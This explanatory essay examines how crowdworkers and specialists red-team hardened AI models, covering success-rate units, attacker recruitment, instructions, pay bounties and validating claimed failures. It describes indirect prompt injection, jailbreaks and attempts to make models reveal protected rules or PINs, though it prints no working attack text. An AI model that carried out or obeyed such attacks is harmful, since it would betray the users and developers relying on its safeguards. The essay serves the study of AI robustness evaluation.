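# How often crowdworkers break robust AI models, and what a low success rate shows

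## How people are used to search for a model's failures

Developers of AI models pay people to look for inputs on which a model fails. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a filter to catch sentences that introduce an injury into a story, and hired contractors to write injuries that the filter would miss. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors needed an average of 44 minutes per success, up from 20 minutes for an earlier version of the filter that had seen no attacks in training. The 44-minute average could mean either that the filter was good or that the contractors were bad at finding its failures.

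### Attackers and adversarial examples

An attacker is a person or program that tries to make a model fail. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has written or altered so that the model gets it wrong. Most of the early research used photographs with tiny alterations. For example, an image classifier might mislabel a picture of a bird after its pixels were shifted very slightly, even though the picture still clearly showed the bird.

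*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) removed the limit on how far the attacker may go and proposed a contest in which a model tells birds from bicycles and the attacker may submit any picture. An attack succeeds if all the human judges agree that the picture clearly shows one of the two and the model confidently names the other. The model may abstain when it is unsure. The injury filter also faced unrestricted attacks, since attackers could submit any story, provided that readers agreed somebody got hurt. Chatbots face them too, because users can type anything.

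This freedom is why the search involves people. An altered photograph keeps the label of the original, so a program can produce and label thousands of such attacks. A newly written sentence has no original, so a reader has to decide whether it contains an injury. Ziegler and colleagues say they used mainly human attackers partly because their task had no automated source of correct answers.

People therefore do two jobs in these exercises, searching and judging, and a designer can sometimes give the judging to a program. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had workers try to make language models break rules, and chose only rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a given PIN. The program was the grader, meaning whoever or whatever decides whether an attempt worked. This limited what the exercise could cover. It left out jailbreaks, in which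 someone talks a model into a request it should refuse, because they were too ambiguous for a program to grade. When people do the judging, the attacker's claim alone is not enough. A validated failure is a claimed failure that independent people or a fixed check have confirmed.

A crowdworker is someone hired for short tasks, usually online, with no particular training in attacking models. The 127 remote workers whom Guo and colleagues recruited across the United States are fairly typical. Their qualifications ranged from high school diplomas to PhDs, and about half held bachelor's degrees. A specialist red-teamer has experience attacking systems at the owner's request, and may do it for a living. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme that invited 405 people, most of whom reported having attacked language models before. Some were full-time bug-bounty hunters, who live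 on the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. Public competitions attract both groups. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues suspected that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results of a competition with 464 entrants.

In adversarial training, developers add the successful attacks to the training data, with the right answers, and train the model again. They may then have the attackers try again. A hardened model has gone through this process or has added safeguards, such as a second model that checks its answers, and known attacks mostly fail against it. The question about the contractors becomes pressing only at this stage. Ziegler and colleagues remark that most earlier projects had picked tasks on which unaided workers found failures easily, whereas their own workers began to struggle after the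 first round of adversarial training.

### What the percentage counts

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, tasks or scenarios in which the attack worked. Depending on which of these is counted, the rate can range from near 0% to near 100%.

In a hypothetical exercise, ten crowdworkers attack a hardened question-answering model on five topics. Each worker spends an hour on each topic, for a total of 50 hours. They try 1,000 inputs as they revise their drafts, then submit 100 finished questions, 14 of which the model gets wrong. Independent checkers reject four of the 14 because the question was unclear or the worker's own answer was wrong, leaving ten validated failures. These come from eight of the 50 worker-topic pairs (two workers each found two failures on one topic) and cover four of the five topics.

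| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 10 of 1,000 inputs tried | 1% |
| Per question | 10 of 100 questions handed in | 10% |
| Per person and task | 8 of 50 pairings of worker and topic | 16% |
| Per scenario | 4 of 5 topics on which anyone succeeded | 80% |
| Per hour | 50 hours for 10 failures | 5 hours per failure |

All five figures are correct, so a developer could accurately report 1% and a critic 80%. The figure per question, called the validated model error rate, is the share of all questions written by the workers that are valid and that the model answers wrongly. Invalid questions stay in the denominator, so careless workers can lower this rate without any change in the model. Time per failure is the total working time, including time that produced no failures, divided by the number of validated failures.

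Success rates in real exercises differ just as widely depending on what is counted. Against a hardened version of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI language model, Guo and colleagues' workers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks but only 0.4% of attempts. Each task assigned one worker to break one system on one type of rule, and took 52 attempts on average. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, entrants tried indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model will read, such as an email, to make it follow instructions it should ignore. They made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the model's responses, submitted only 67,634 for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, and all 13 models failed at least once. The gap was wider still in an earlier competition. *Security Challenges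 in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that about 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but entrants broke every model on every behaviour they were asked to target, a rate of 100%.

Studies also differ in what they count as an attempt. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports 82 attempts by 20 people in 45-minute sessions, and each attempt was a whole conversation, with 6.7 exchanges on average. Fifty-two attempts succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous, so the success rate was 63%, or 80% if the ambiguous cases count as successes. The rate would have been far lower if the study had counted each message as an attempt.

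Some of these units are related through the number of tries. If each try has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this formula to criticize a published comparison in which one automated attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first attack was in effect counted as meeting a goal if any of 392 responses met it, while the rival got one response per goal. Even if each try has only a 1% chance of working, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success.

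In the invented exercise, a success rate of 1% per attempt and 20 attempts per worker and topic would predict 18%, close to the 16% in the table. But the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. In practice, workers learn and get bored, and some topics produce a failure at once while others never do. A rate per task therefore means little without the number of attempts, and the formula alone isn't enough to convert it to another unit.

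### Ordinary inputs and the worst input

Average-case reliability concerns failures on ordinary inputs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, starts from the way software engineers calculate it. Let P(x) be how often the input x occurs in use, and let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is Σ P(x)F(x), summed over all inputs. Two groups of users who send different inputs can therefore experience different failure rates from the same model.

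Worst-case reliability depends on whether anyone could find an input that makes the model fail. The probability of that input, P(x), doesn't matter, because an attacker can search for it instead of waiting for it to occur.

Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products that shows why the number of faults found doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter failures. About a third of the observed faults each surfaced about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A team could therefore report a long list of validated failures whose repair would hardly affect ordinary users. The rarity of these faults offers no protection against an attacker, though, who triggers them on purpose.

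On ordinary story continuations, the injury filter missed 2 injuries out of 2,447, and so did the version without adversarial training. But contractors could get an injury past either version in under an hour on average.

A language model can respond differently to the same input on different tries, so F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and one harmless response does not show that the input will never produce a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which harmful outputs were rare for an apparently safe model but would still occur at the scale of deployment. For example, a hypothetical model that gives one harmful response in a million would give about a hundred in a hundred million responses.

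Human attackers try inputs with their own frequencies, A(x), so their success rate per attempt is Σ A(x)F(x). This rate doesn't directly measure either kind of reliability. A(x) is very different from ordinary use because the attackers are looking for failures, and they may miss the worst input because they can only try what occurs to them in the time they have. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a system without a single catastrophic failure in deployment, but accepted that very low failure rates are hard to measure. They instead measured the failure rate on inputs that attackers had made and how hard it was to find a new failure. Brown and colleagues planned a stricter rule for their contest, under which a single confident mistake would break a defence and the main prize would go to the first model to remain unbroken for 90 days.

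### Two readings of a low rate

Suppose attackers work for a week and succeed on 1% of attempts. This could happen because failures are rare, with F(x) at or near zero almost everywhere a determined attacker might look. It could also happen because the model has plenty of failures in places where these attackers seldom look, so that A(x) is tiny wherever F(x) is large. A developer who believes failures are rare has some grounds for releasing the model, but one who suspects the attackers are missing failures should find better attackers before concluding anything.

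Guo and colleagues had the same people attack the original GPT-5-Mini and a hardened version. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the hardened version, even though they made more attempts per task against the latter. This shows that the workers could find failures and that hardening made their job harder, but the comparison covers only these workers and the inputs they think of. In the same paper, an automated attacker trained with a reward for each success started with a low success rate against the hardened model and improved steadily, which shows that the model had more failures than the attacker's first attempts suggested.

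Similar doubts apply to Redwood's contractors. Daniel Ziegler, first author of the original paper, concedes in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the filter was not robust. Most of the failures the contractors had found were borderline, such as an injury that a character only hints at, because their task was to push the filter's estimate of injury as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. Many also found a simple tactic and kept using it. A colleague using Redwood's own rewriting software then produced a blatant failure in around 40 minutes.

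*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey from 2026, makes the wider claim that red-teaming regularly fails to identify failures before deployment.

As a remedy, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) proposes better tools for eliciting failures from models. Still, attackers may have low success rates against some models because those models have few failures left. A model can also have few failures left and face attackers who miss most of them.

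## Recruiting, instructing and paying the attackers

The organizers of such an exercise choose the attackers, write their instructions, and decide how long they work and how much to pay them for a success. Any of these choices can change the success rate even if the model stays the same. The evidence on how much each one matters is patchy. One large experiment tested instructions, but its attackers were language models. There is a little data on practice and hardly any on pay.

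### Choosing the attackers

Marketplaces for small online tasks let organisers hire many attackers quickly and screen them by how often past employers accepted their work. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to fool a question-answering model by writing questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers had to be in Canada, the UK or the US, have at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and go through an induction before they started. The researchers later removed the work of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. Of the 1,931 people who took part, 1,559 contributed to the final data.

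A high approval rate suggests that a worker follows instructions carefully, but it is a doubtful predictor of skill at finding a model's weak spots. It might even select against that skill, since a person who has kept a 98% record over a thousand tasks has learned to submit what the employer expects. The 80% rule could have a similar effect. A question that fools a strong model may well be close to the limit of what checkers consider fair, so an ambitious attacker is more likely to be removed than a cautious one. Both filters give cleaner data but may also lower the success rate.

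An organiser who hires contractors can keep the same people for longer, train them and talk to them about what they find. But a small group has fewer ideas. For example, many of Redwood's contractors relied on a single tactic.

An open competition, where the organiser screens nobody, can attract specialists whom a task marketplace wouldn't supply, but the organiser doesn't control who enters or how long they stay. If a few skilled entrants account for much of the result, as Dziemian and colleagues suspected of their own competition, a repeat without them could give a much lower success rate. Failed attempts by casual entrants also lower the rate.

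Researchers may also choose attackers for their knowledge of the subject. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, the researchers looked for stereotypes about graduates of South Korea's regional universities, and recruited people who had felt the effects of those stereotypes. They chose 20 of the 117 people who expressed interest, after excluding seven with signs of trauma. Several participants based their attacks on discrimination they had experienced. Participants who were more sensitive to bias also recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but this may be partly circular. Participants judged for themselves whether a response was harmful, so a more sensitive person would count more successes among the same responses.

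For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan wrote 100 questions to fool a question-answering model. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They succeeded with all four of their science questions and five of seven on literature, but with only eight of 23 on sport and six of 16 on history. They attribute the difference partly to their familiarity with the subjects and partly to the passages, because narrative text was easier to work with than lists of facts and figures. They advise recruiting experts for technical subjects and crowdworkers for general knowledge.

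The platform credited the three researchers with fooling the model on about 45 of the 100 questions. The crowdworkers of Bartolo and colleagues, who faced a model from the same line of research, succeeded on 1.86% of theirs. The difference may not be due to expertise alone, because the two exercises differed in other ways. Independent checkers had confirmed the crowdworkers' successes but had not yet checked the researchers'. The crowdworkers also had to write five questions about each passage they took on, while the researchers could skip any passage on which they agreed the model would be hard to fool, and they did not count how many they skipped. Letting attackers choose their targets inflates the success rate per question, because the hardest targets are left out of the calculation.

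### Instructions

Through the instructions, the organiser decides what counts as a failure and where the attackers will look for one. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four of these concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine have to do with the exercise around it:

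- the attackers' expertise
- the system they attack and the interface they use
- the rules about what they may do
- their role, since some only write attacks while others also judge or report them
- the method of evaluation
- the required format of reports
- limits on time or on the number of queries
- whether everyone works at the same time
- incentives

Exercises differ widely in what they ask attackers to do and how long they give them. One just asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Two teams could test the same system for the same kind of harm with almost entirely different instructions. Readers often can't tell when this has happened, because some organisers withhold their instructions and others never describe them.

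To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions written for human attackers by Anthropic, Meta, the AI security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. The least specific version named only the kind of harm. The middle version named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the most specific version added one particular harm within that subtype.

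The same language model then acted as the attacker, producing 100 attacks from each of the 45 sets against each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. Some responses failed for technical reasons. A second language model graded the remaining 20,812 on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. The rates below are shares of these graded attacks.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
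|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Naming only the kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Naming a subtype | 16.1% |
| Naming one particular harm | 17.3% |

Examples made the largest difference in the raw rates, raising success by about half. Instruction length was the strongest predictor in the statistical analysis, and medium instructions did worse than short or long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge and long ones supply useful material, while medium ones restrict the attacker without supplying enough. They proposed this explanation after the fact, and the experiment did not test it. It is also unclear whether short or long instructions work better. Long ones did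 slightly better in the raw rates, but short ones did better once the analysis adjusted for other factors.

The average success rates at each level of specificity combine opposite trends. As the instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%, which accounts for the entire rebound in the table. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the kind of harm and 5.1% when they named a subtype. The more explicit attacks seem to have triggered refusals.

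The experimenters controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Length, examples and definitions came from the five original texts. A text with examples always kept them, along with everything else that set it apart, so comparing instructions with and without examples amounts to comparing a handful of documents from different organisations. The result for definitions is also statistically weak (p = 0.042). The whole analysis, including the choice of target model, explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. However, the main patterns reappeared when a proprietary frontier model was the attacker, and again when it was the target.

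The attackers in this experiment were simulated, so any conclusion about crowdworkers is an inference, and Feffer and colleagues say themselves that simulations can't replace research with people. Some of the effects look more likely to carry over than others. A target that refuses explicit requests should refuse them whoever writes them. The effect of definitions is less likely to carry over, because a formal definition of harm may make a language model more cautious as an attacker but wouldn't do the same to a crowdworker who has agreed to the job. A definition could even help people by keeping them from wasting time on responses that don't count.

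The participatory study provides a little direct evidence on giving attackers examples. It gave its 20 participants optional templates, with examples from unrelated subjects so as not to steer them towards particular attacks. Most kept the templates open throughout and said they helped, but would have preferred examples closer to the task, including other participants' successes. Such examples would probably have raised the success rate, but they would also have led participants to try the same few attacks. An organiser who wants to know how many different failures a model has may therefore prefer to leave them out and accept a lower success rate.

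Feffer and colleagues also argue that an exercise can't rule out harms that attackers weren't instructed to look for. This applies to both human and automated attackers. A team that finds no failures in a domain its instructions barely mention has learned very little about the model there.

### Feedback, practice and fatigue

Attackers improve by seeing what happened to their last attempt. Guo and colleagues tested their hardened model on a fixed set of attacks that people had written earlier, and separately asked workers to keep revising their attacks against the live model. They consider the live test more realistic. A low success rate is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when attackers can't see the results of their attempts.

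More feedback isn't always better. Seeing the filter's score led Redwood's contractors towards borderline cases. Feedback can also be wrong. The platform that Romero Diaz and colleagues used marked the model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the attacker's own answer. For ten of their 100 questions, the platform recorded no failure but the researchers judged that the model had failed. An attacker who believes the platform in such a case will drop an approach that works. This lowers the recorded success rate, both because the platform missed the failure and because nobody tries the follow-ups.

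The same exercise provides some data on the effect of practice. In the sessions where one person worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model was 0 in the first session, then 0.44, 0.50 and 0.61. The model stayed the same throughout, so learning is a natural explanation. But these sessions produced only 43 counted questions, or about eleven each, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.61 amounts to roughly one question. The platform also assigned passages at random, and some topics were easier than others. Sessions with two people showed no clear trend (0.57, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62), possibly because the pairs kept changing.

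Most participants in the participatory study had no success at first. After they got their first harmful response, their attacks improved markedly, becoming more sophisticated and succeeding more often. They had 45 minutes, and 14 of the 20 said this was too short. If this pattern is general, a short exercise against a hardened model is likely to understate what participants can do, because many will run out of time before a first success they could learn from. Romero Diaz and colleagues recommend practice runs before data collection. An organiser who uses them should say so when reporting the result, because excluding the weaker early attempts raises the success rate.

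Practice also complicates comparisons between models. If everyone attacks the old model first and the hardened one second, the attackers will have improved by the time they reach the second, which makes the benefit of hardening look smaller than it is. Guo and colleagues gave each worker ten tasks, and no worker met the same type of rule twice. Workers therefore couldn't reuse an attack that had broken a rule on one model against the same rule on another, though general skill could still carry over.

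Working in groups did not help Romero Diaz and colleagues much. Each success took about 26 person-minutes for one person, 46 for a pair and 74 for a group of three. All three succeeded roughly once every 23 to 26 minutes of elapsed time, so the second and third person added almost nothing. One reason may be that group members disagreed about what would work, since their private confidence ratings for the questions correlated only weakly to moderately. But they found working in pairs more fun and less tedious, which could matter over a long exercise. The groups of three did worst, with success ratios of 0.50 and 0.33. Their members were often tired of getting so little done and sometimes submitted a question without finishing the discussion.

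How quickly attackers tire is largely unknown. After their 45 minutes, participants in the participatory study rated their effort at 8.40 out of 10 on average, mental demand at 7.00 and frustration at 5.75. Their distress had also risen sharply, one person asked to stop ten minutes early, and five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These people were trying to elicit insults to a group they belonged to, which must be harder to bear than getting a model to reveal a PIN. Participants gave these ratings only at the end, so the ratings don't show when the work began to hurt performance. An organiser could easily find out by reporting the success rate separately for each hour or session, since practice may raise the rate before fatigue lowers it, and a single average would not show either change.

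### Pay

The participatory study paid participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, regardless of what they found. They still reported a great deal of effort, but they cared about the subject and were attacking ordinary chatbots, which they could break fairly often. Someone with a flat fee and no personal stake, facing a hardened model, loses nothing by giving up early. Most organisers who want persistence therefore tie some of the pay to success.

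The simplest way to reward attackers is to pay a bonus for each validated failure. Bartolo and colleagues did this on top of equal base pay, and let workers submit questions that the model answered correctly. Requiring validation removes the reward for false claims. But workers rarely earn the bonus against a strong model. At a validated model error rate of 1.86%, a worker earned it about once in 54 questions. These workers spent a median of 61.5 seconds per question, compared with 57.2 seconds for workers who had no model to beat and no bonus to win, which suggests that they didn't search hard for failures. A bonus for every failure also makes it profitable to repeat one successful attack with small changes, which inflates the success rate per attempt but reveals little new.

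Competitions often use a prize pool, a fixed sum that the organiser divides among the best entrants. The organiser knows the cost in advance, and a large prize can attract specialists. But if every successful attack earns the same points, sensible entrants will attack weak models and leave the strongest one alone. The low success rate of attacks on that model would then partly reflect where entrants chose to spend their time. Entrants who see that they can't win a prize may also stop trying, unless they are competing for fun.

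Guo and colleagues designed a bounty that paid each winner more when the task was harder. Each combination of system and rule had a pot containing $30 for every worker assigned to it. The workers who succeeded split the pot, on top of their base pay. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the pot was usually $510. A single winner took all of it, while 17 winners would have got $30 each.

The effect on incentives is easiest to see with some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that all 17 workers have the same chance p of success, that their results are independent, and that nobody is paid if everyone fails. The pot is paid out with probability 1 − (1 − p)^17, and by symmetry each worker can expect a seventeenth of it. Dividing by the worker's own chance of success gives the average value of a success:

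$30 × [1 − (1 − p)^17] / p

A success is worth about $83 on the original model and $225 on the hardened one, at the success rates per task that Guo and colleagues observed. The table compares these amounts with a flat bonus of $83 per success.

| | Original model (36.2%) | Hardened model (11.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat bonus: value of a success | $83 | $83 |
| Flat bonus: average earnings per worker | $30 | $10 |
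| Shared bounty: value of a success | $83 | $225 |
| Shared bounty: average earnings per worker | $30 | $26 |

Under the flat bonus, a worker assigned to the hardened model can expect to earn a third as much as one assigned to the original, whereas the shared bounty gives them nearly the same expected earnings. The shared bounty also rewards extra effort more on the hardened model. If another hour of work would raise a worker's chance of success by ten percentage points, it is worth about $23 there, compared with $8 on the original. The organiser never pays more than $30 per assignment in bounties, so the maximum cost is fixed from the start.

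The shared pot discourages workers from passing on what they have found. If two people have succeeded, each stands to receive $255. Helping a third cuts this to $170, which costs each of them $85, whereas under a flat bonus it would cost them nothing. Preventing sharing was one of the pot's purposes, because Guo and colleagues didn't want one person's discovery to show up as 17 successes and make individual attackers look more capable than they are. The deterrent relies on the workers being strangers. A group of 17 friends could agree to share every discovery and take $30 each whenever any of them succeeded, which gives the same average earnings with much less risk.

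Real workers don't have equal chances, which could weaken the scheme. Someone who suspects that two experts are working on the same combination expects a smaller share and has less reason to persist. Workers also have to guess how hard a target is for everybody else, since a pot that looks generous may belong to a rule that nobody can break. Guo and colleagues take the higher number of attempts per task on the hardened model as a sign of greater effort. That interpretation fits their design, but the number isn't strong evidence for it, because people who succeed early can stop, so a harder target would raise the average number of attempts under almost any pay scheme.

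A search found no experiment that varied attackers' pay and measured their success rate against an AI model. The closest is a comparison in *Models in the Loop*, which randomly assigned workers either to simply write questions or to try to beat the model. The validated model error rate was 0.63% for the first group and 1.86% for the second. But only the second group was told to fool the model, saw its answers, and could earn the bonus, so the threefold increase can't be attributed to money alone.

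The gap is a little surprising, because researchers in a related field do vary pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments on how people make decisions with help from AI, found that 36 of 97 papers mentioned using or manipulating incentives, and some of them compared high bonuses with low ones.

The nearest evidence that measures how pay affects fault-finding comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, examined 957 bugs that 487 people reported to the programme in 2023 and 2024. After the increase, people reported about 13 more bugs each month, a rise of 37%, although the statistical tests did not firmly establish that the higher rewards caused this rise. The response was clearer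 for the most valuable bugs. Experienced participants turned to more valuable targets, and a small number of highly productive newcomers joined, though the overall number of newcomers did not go up.

This suggests that higher pay for attacking a hardened model might do more to find rare, serious failures than to increase the total. But some of Google's gain came from attracting better people, possibly drawing them away from other companies' programmes. An organiser who has already hired a fixed group of crowdworkers can't get that part of the benefit, so higher pay will help only if it makes them try harder. In a 2015 Mechanical Turk experiment by Ho and others, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, larger bonuses worked if workers believed that effort would improve their results. After fifty failed attempts on a hardened model, a worker may well have stopped believing that, in which case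 doubling the bonus would change little. An organiser could test this fairly simply by randomly assigning workers to different bonuses against the same hardened model and comparing how many validated failures each group finds per hour.

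## Checking that a claimed failure is real

An attacker who earns a bonus for each failure has a reason to claim as many as possible, but many false claims are probably honest mistakes. Someone who has spent half an hour on a story wants to see an injury in it, and someone who writes a question with one answer in mind may not notice that another is also correct. The organiser therefore needs someone else to check each claim before counting it.

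Claimed failures are harder for a second reviewer to judge once a model has been hardened. Attackers find the blatant failures first, and adversarial training fixes most of them, so reasonable people disagree about a larger share of those that remain. This makes checking less reliable, and because successes are also rarer, a few mistakes can change the result.

### How failures become ambiguous

Ziegler and colleagues gave their story labellers a fairly exact definition of an injury. The new sentence had to introduce an injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an existing one was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death counted. A longer document covered edge cases. Labellers also had to get ten test snippets right, and the researchers audited some of their later work.

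Despite these precautions, pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples in the final test, compared with 0.391% of ordinary story continuations. Part of this gap is expected, since nearly 98% of the ordinary continuations contained no injury and most were presumably easy to label. But an organiser has to count the attackers' submissions, so the higher disagreement rate is the relevant one.

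Successful attacks on the more heavily trained versions of the filter also tended to get lower severity ratings. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each of four versions from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which version each attack had fooled. The worst attack on the original filter involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst on the final version only implied that a character's father was dead. One person's ratings of forty snippets are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the contractors' shift towards borderline injuries.

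The ordinary stories show a hint of the same shift. The original and final versions each missed two injuries there, but one of the original's misses clearly mentioned a character who had died, while both of the final version's were debatable. In one, a character who had looked unwell could have been ill or just drunk. A bare count would have treated all four misses as equal, though two per version are far too few to establish a trend.

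The answer options given to labellers also affect how many failures are counted. During training, labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them, "unsure" was missing from the final test, and many borderline examples were labelled "yes". Labellers found an injury in only 46% of the training examples that people wrote without Redwood's rewriting software, even though attackers were supposed to submit a story only if they believed somebody in it got hurt. For examples that contractors wrote with the software, the figure was 62% in training and 84% in the final test. The missing option may explain some of this rise, although the contractors had also had more practice by then. The 44 minutes per success reported for the filter may therefore include some borderline injuries, and a clear-cut one would have taken longer.

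### Asking other people

In Redwood's final test, two contractors labelled each claimed injury, and if they disagreed, a third decided. This gives the same verdict as a majority vote among three people, but the third person reads only the disputed cases. At a disagreement rate of 10.2%, it takes about 2.1 labels per example instead of three.

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used the same procedure and reported the success rate before and after checking. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph, wrote questions about it for a model to answer, and flagged answers they thought were wrong. They could stop once they had fooled the model or tried ten questions. Two other workers then judged whether the answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the photograph was necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third worker broke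 ties.

| | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 75,669 | 100% |
| Claimed as failures | 33,074 | 43.71% |
| Validated as failures | 28,522 | 37.69% |

The checkers rejected 4,552 claimed failures, about one in seven. These false claims hardly affect the conclusion about an unhardened model that workers could fool in about five tries. But they were 6% of all the questions written. If attackers made false claims at the same rate against a hardened model that actually failed on 1% of questions, the claimed failure rate would be about 7%.

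Validating the claims took at least 66,000 judgements. Sheng and colleagues then collected ten answers to each surviving question, about 285,000 in total, to establish the right answer. People could also mark a question as unanswerable, and this was the most common answer to questions that called for neither a number nor a yes or no. A program that always gave it would have scored about 9% on those questions, so some bad questions had got past the checkers. Most of the questions in the full set were probably clear enough, since people agreed with each other more often on them than on an ordinary set of the same kind, although differences in how the two sets were collected could also explain the higher agreement.

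Brown and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for their contest, which used pictures of birds and bicycles. At least three paid judges would look at each picture, and any uncertain judge would be enough to reject it. A judge could answer "definitely yes" only if confident that no other judge would guess "no". The bird or bicycle would also have to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off.

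Under the contest rules, a defender who thought an accepted picture was ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which could ask more judges or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal in exceptional cases, but Brown and colleagues expected them to find it easier to submit a similar picture. Before awarding the main prize, the board would re-examine every picture the judges had rejected, in case one of them had been a real failure. Because people had to check every submission, each team could send in only ten a day. Teams could still test as many pictures as they liked on their own computers, since they had a full copy of the model.

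To see how the choice of rule affects the count, suppose each judge accepts 90% of real failures and 10% of false claims, and the judges' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Real failures accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Unanimity suits a contest in which one confirmed mistake defeats a model, because a false acceptance would wrongly decide the result, while an attacker whose picture is rejected can try again. It is less suited to measuring a success rate, because it discards more than a quarter of the real failures. The majority rule would do less well in practice than in the table. Judges who read the same ambiguous sentence are likely to misread it in the same way, so a third opinion adds less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

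### Testing whether people can do better

A checker who sees the model's answer and knows that someone has called it wrong may be inclined to agree. One way to avoid this is to have other people answer the question without seeing the model's answer or knowing that it was called wrong. If they do no better than the model, the question may be too obscure or badly worded to count as evidence of a weakness in the model.

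Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned this into a measure called AdvScore, which is high when skilled people tend to get a question right and skilled models tend to get it wrong. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that someone answers correctly is

P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the person's or model's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, γ is how strongly the result depends on skill, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method estimates all three quantities from a table of who got which questions right.

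Checking whether more skilled people do better on a question can separate hard questions from bad ones. Sung and colleagues give the example of asking for "a capital of Georgia", which could mean the American state or the country. The share of people who get this right might be the same as for a hard question about who founded Tbilisi, so that share alone can't show which question is bad. But more skilled people will do better on the hard question, while skill doesn't help anyone guess which Georgia the writer meant.

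The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The main part of the score, μ, is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average for their own group. The score falls with δ, which measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, and rises with κ, which measures how well the question distinguishes strong answerers from weak ones. For a question asking which country has the world's largest desalination plant, skilled models were more likely than skilled people to answer correctly, so μ was −0.192. With δ at 0.147 and κ at 0.98, the score was −0.33, and the question failed the test.

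Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScores for four collections of questions that were meant to be easier for people than for models. Two scored below zero, at −0.07 and −0.21, so models did better than people on those questions. The other two scored 0.13 and 0.31. The team's own collection scored highest, which isn't surprising, because the team had rewarded its writers for questions with high AdvScores. The scores also change as models improve. The collection that scored 0.13 had been the most adversarial of the four against 2020 models.

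The penalty for ambiguity is rather weak. The average deviation among numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so even the greatest possible disagreement reduces a score by only a third. When μ is negative, the division moves the score towards zero, which makes an ambiguous question look slightly better than a clear one. An organiser who uses AdvScore may want to remove ambiguous questions first.

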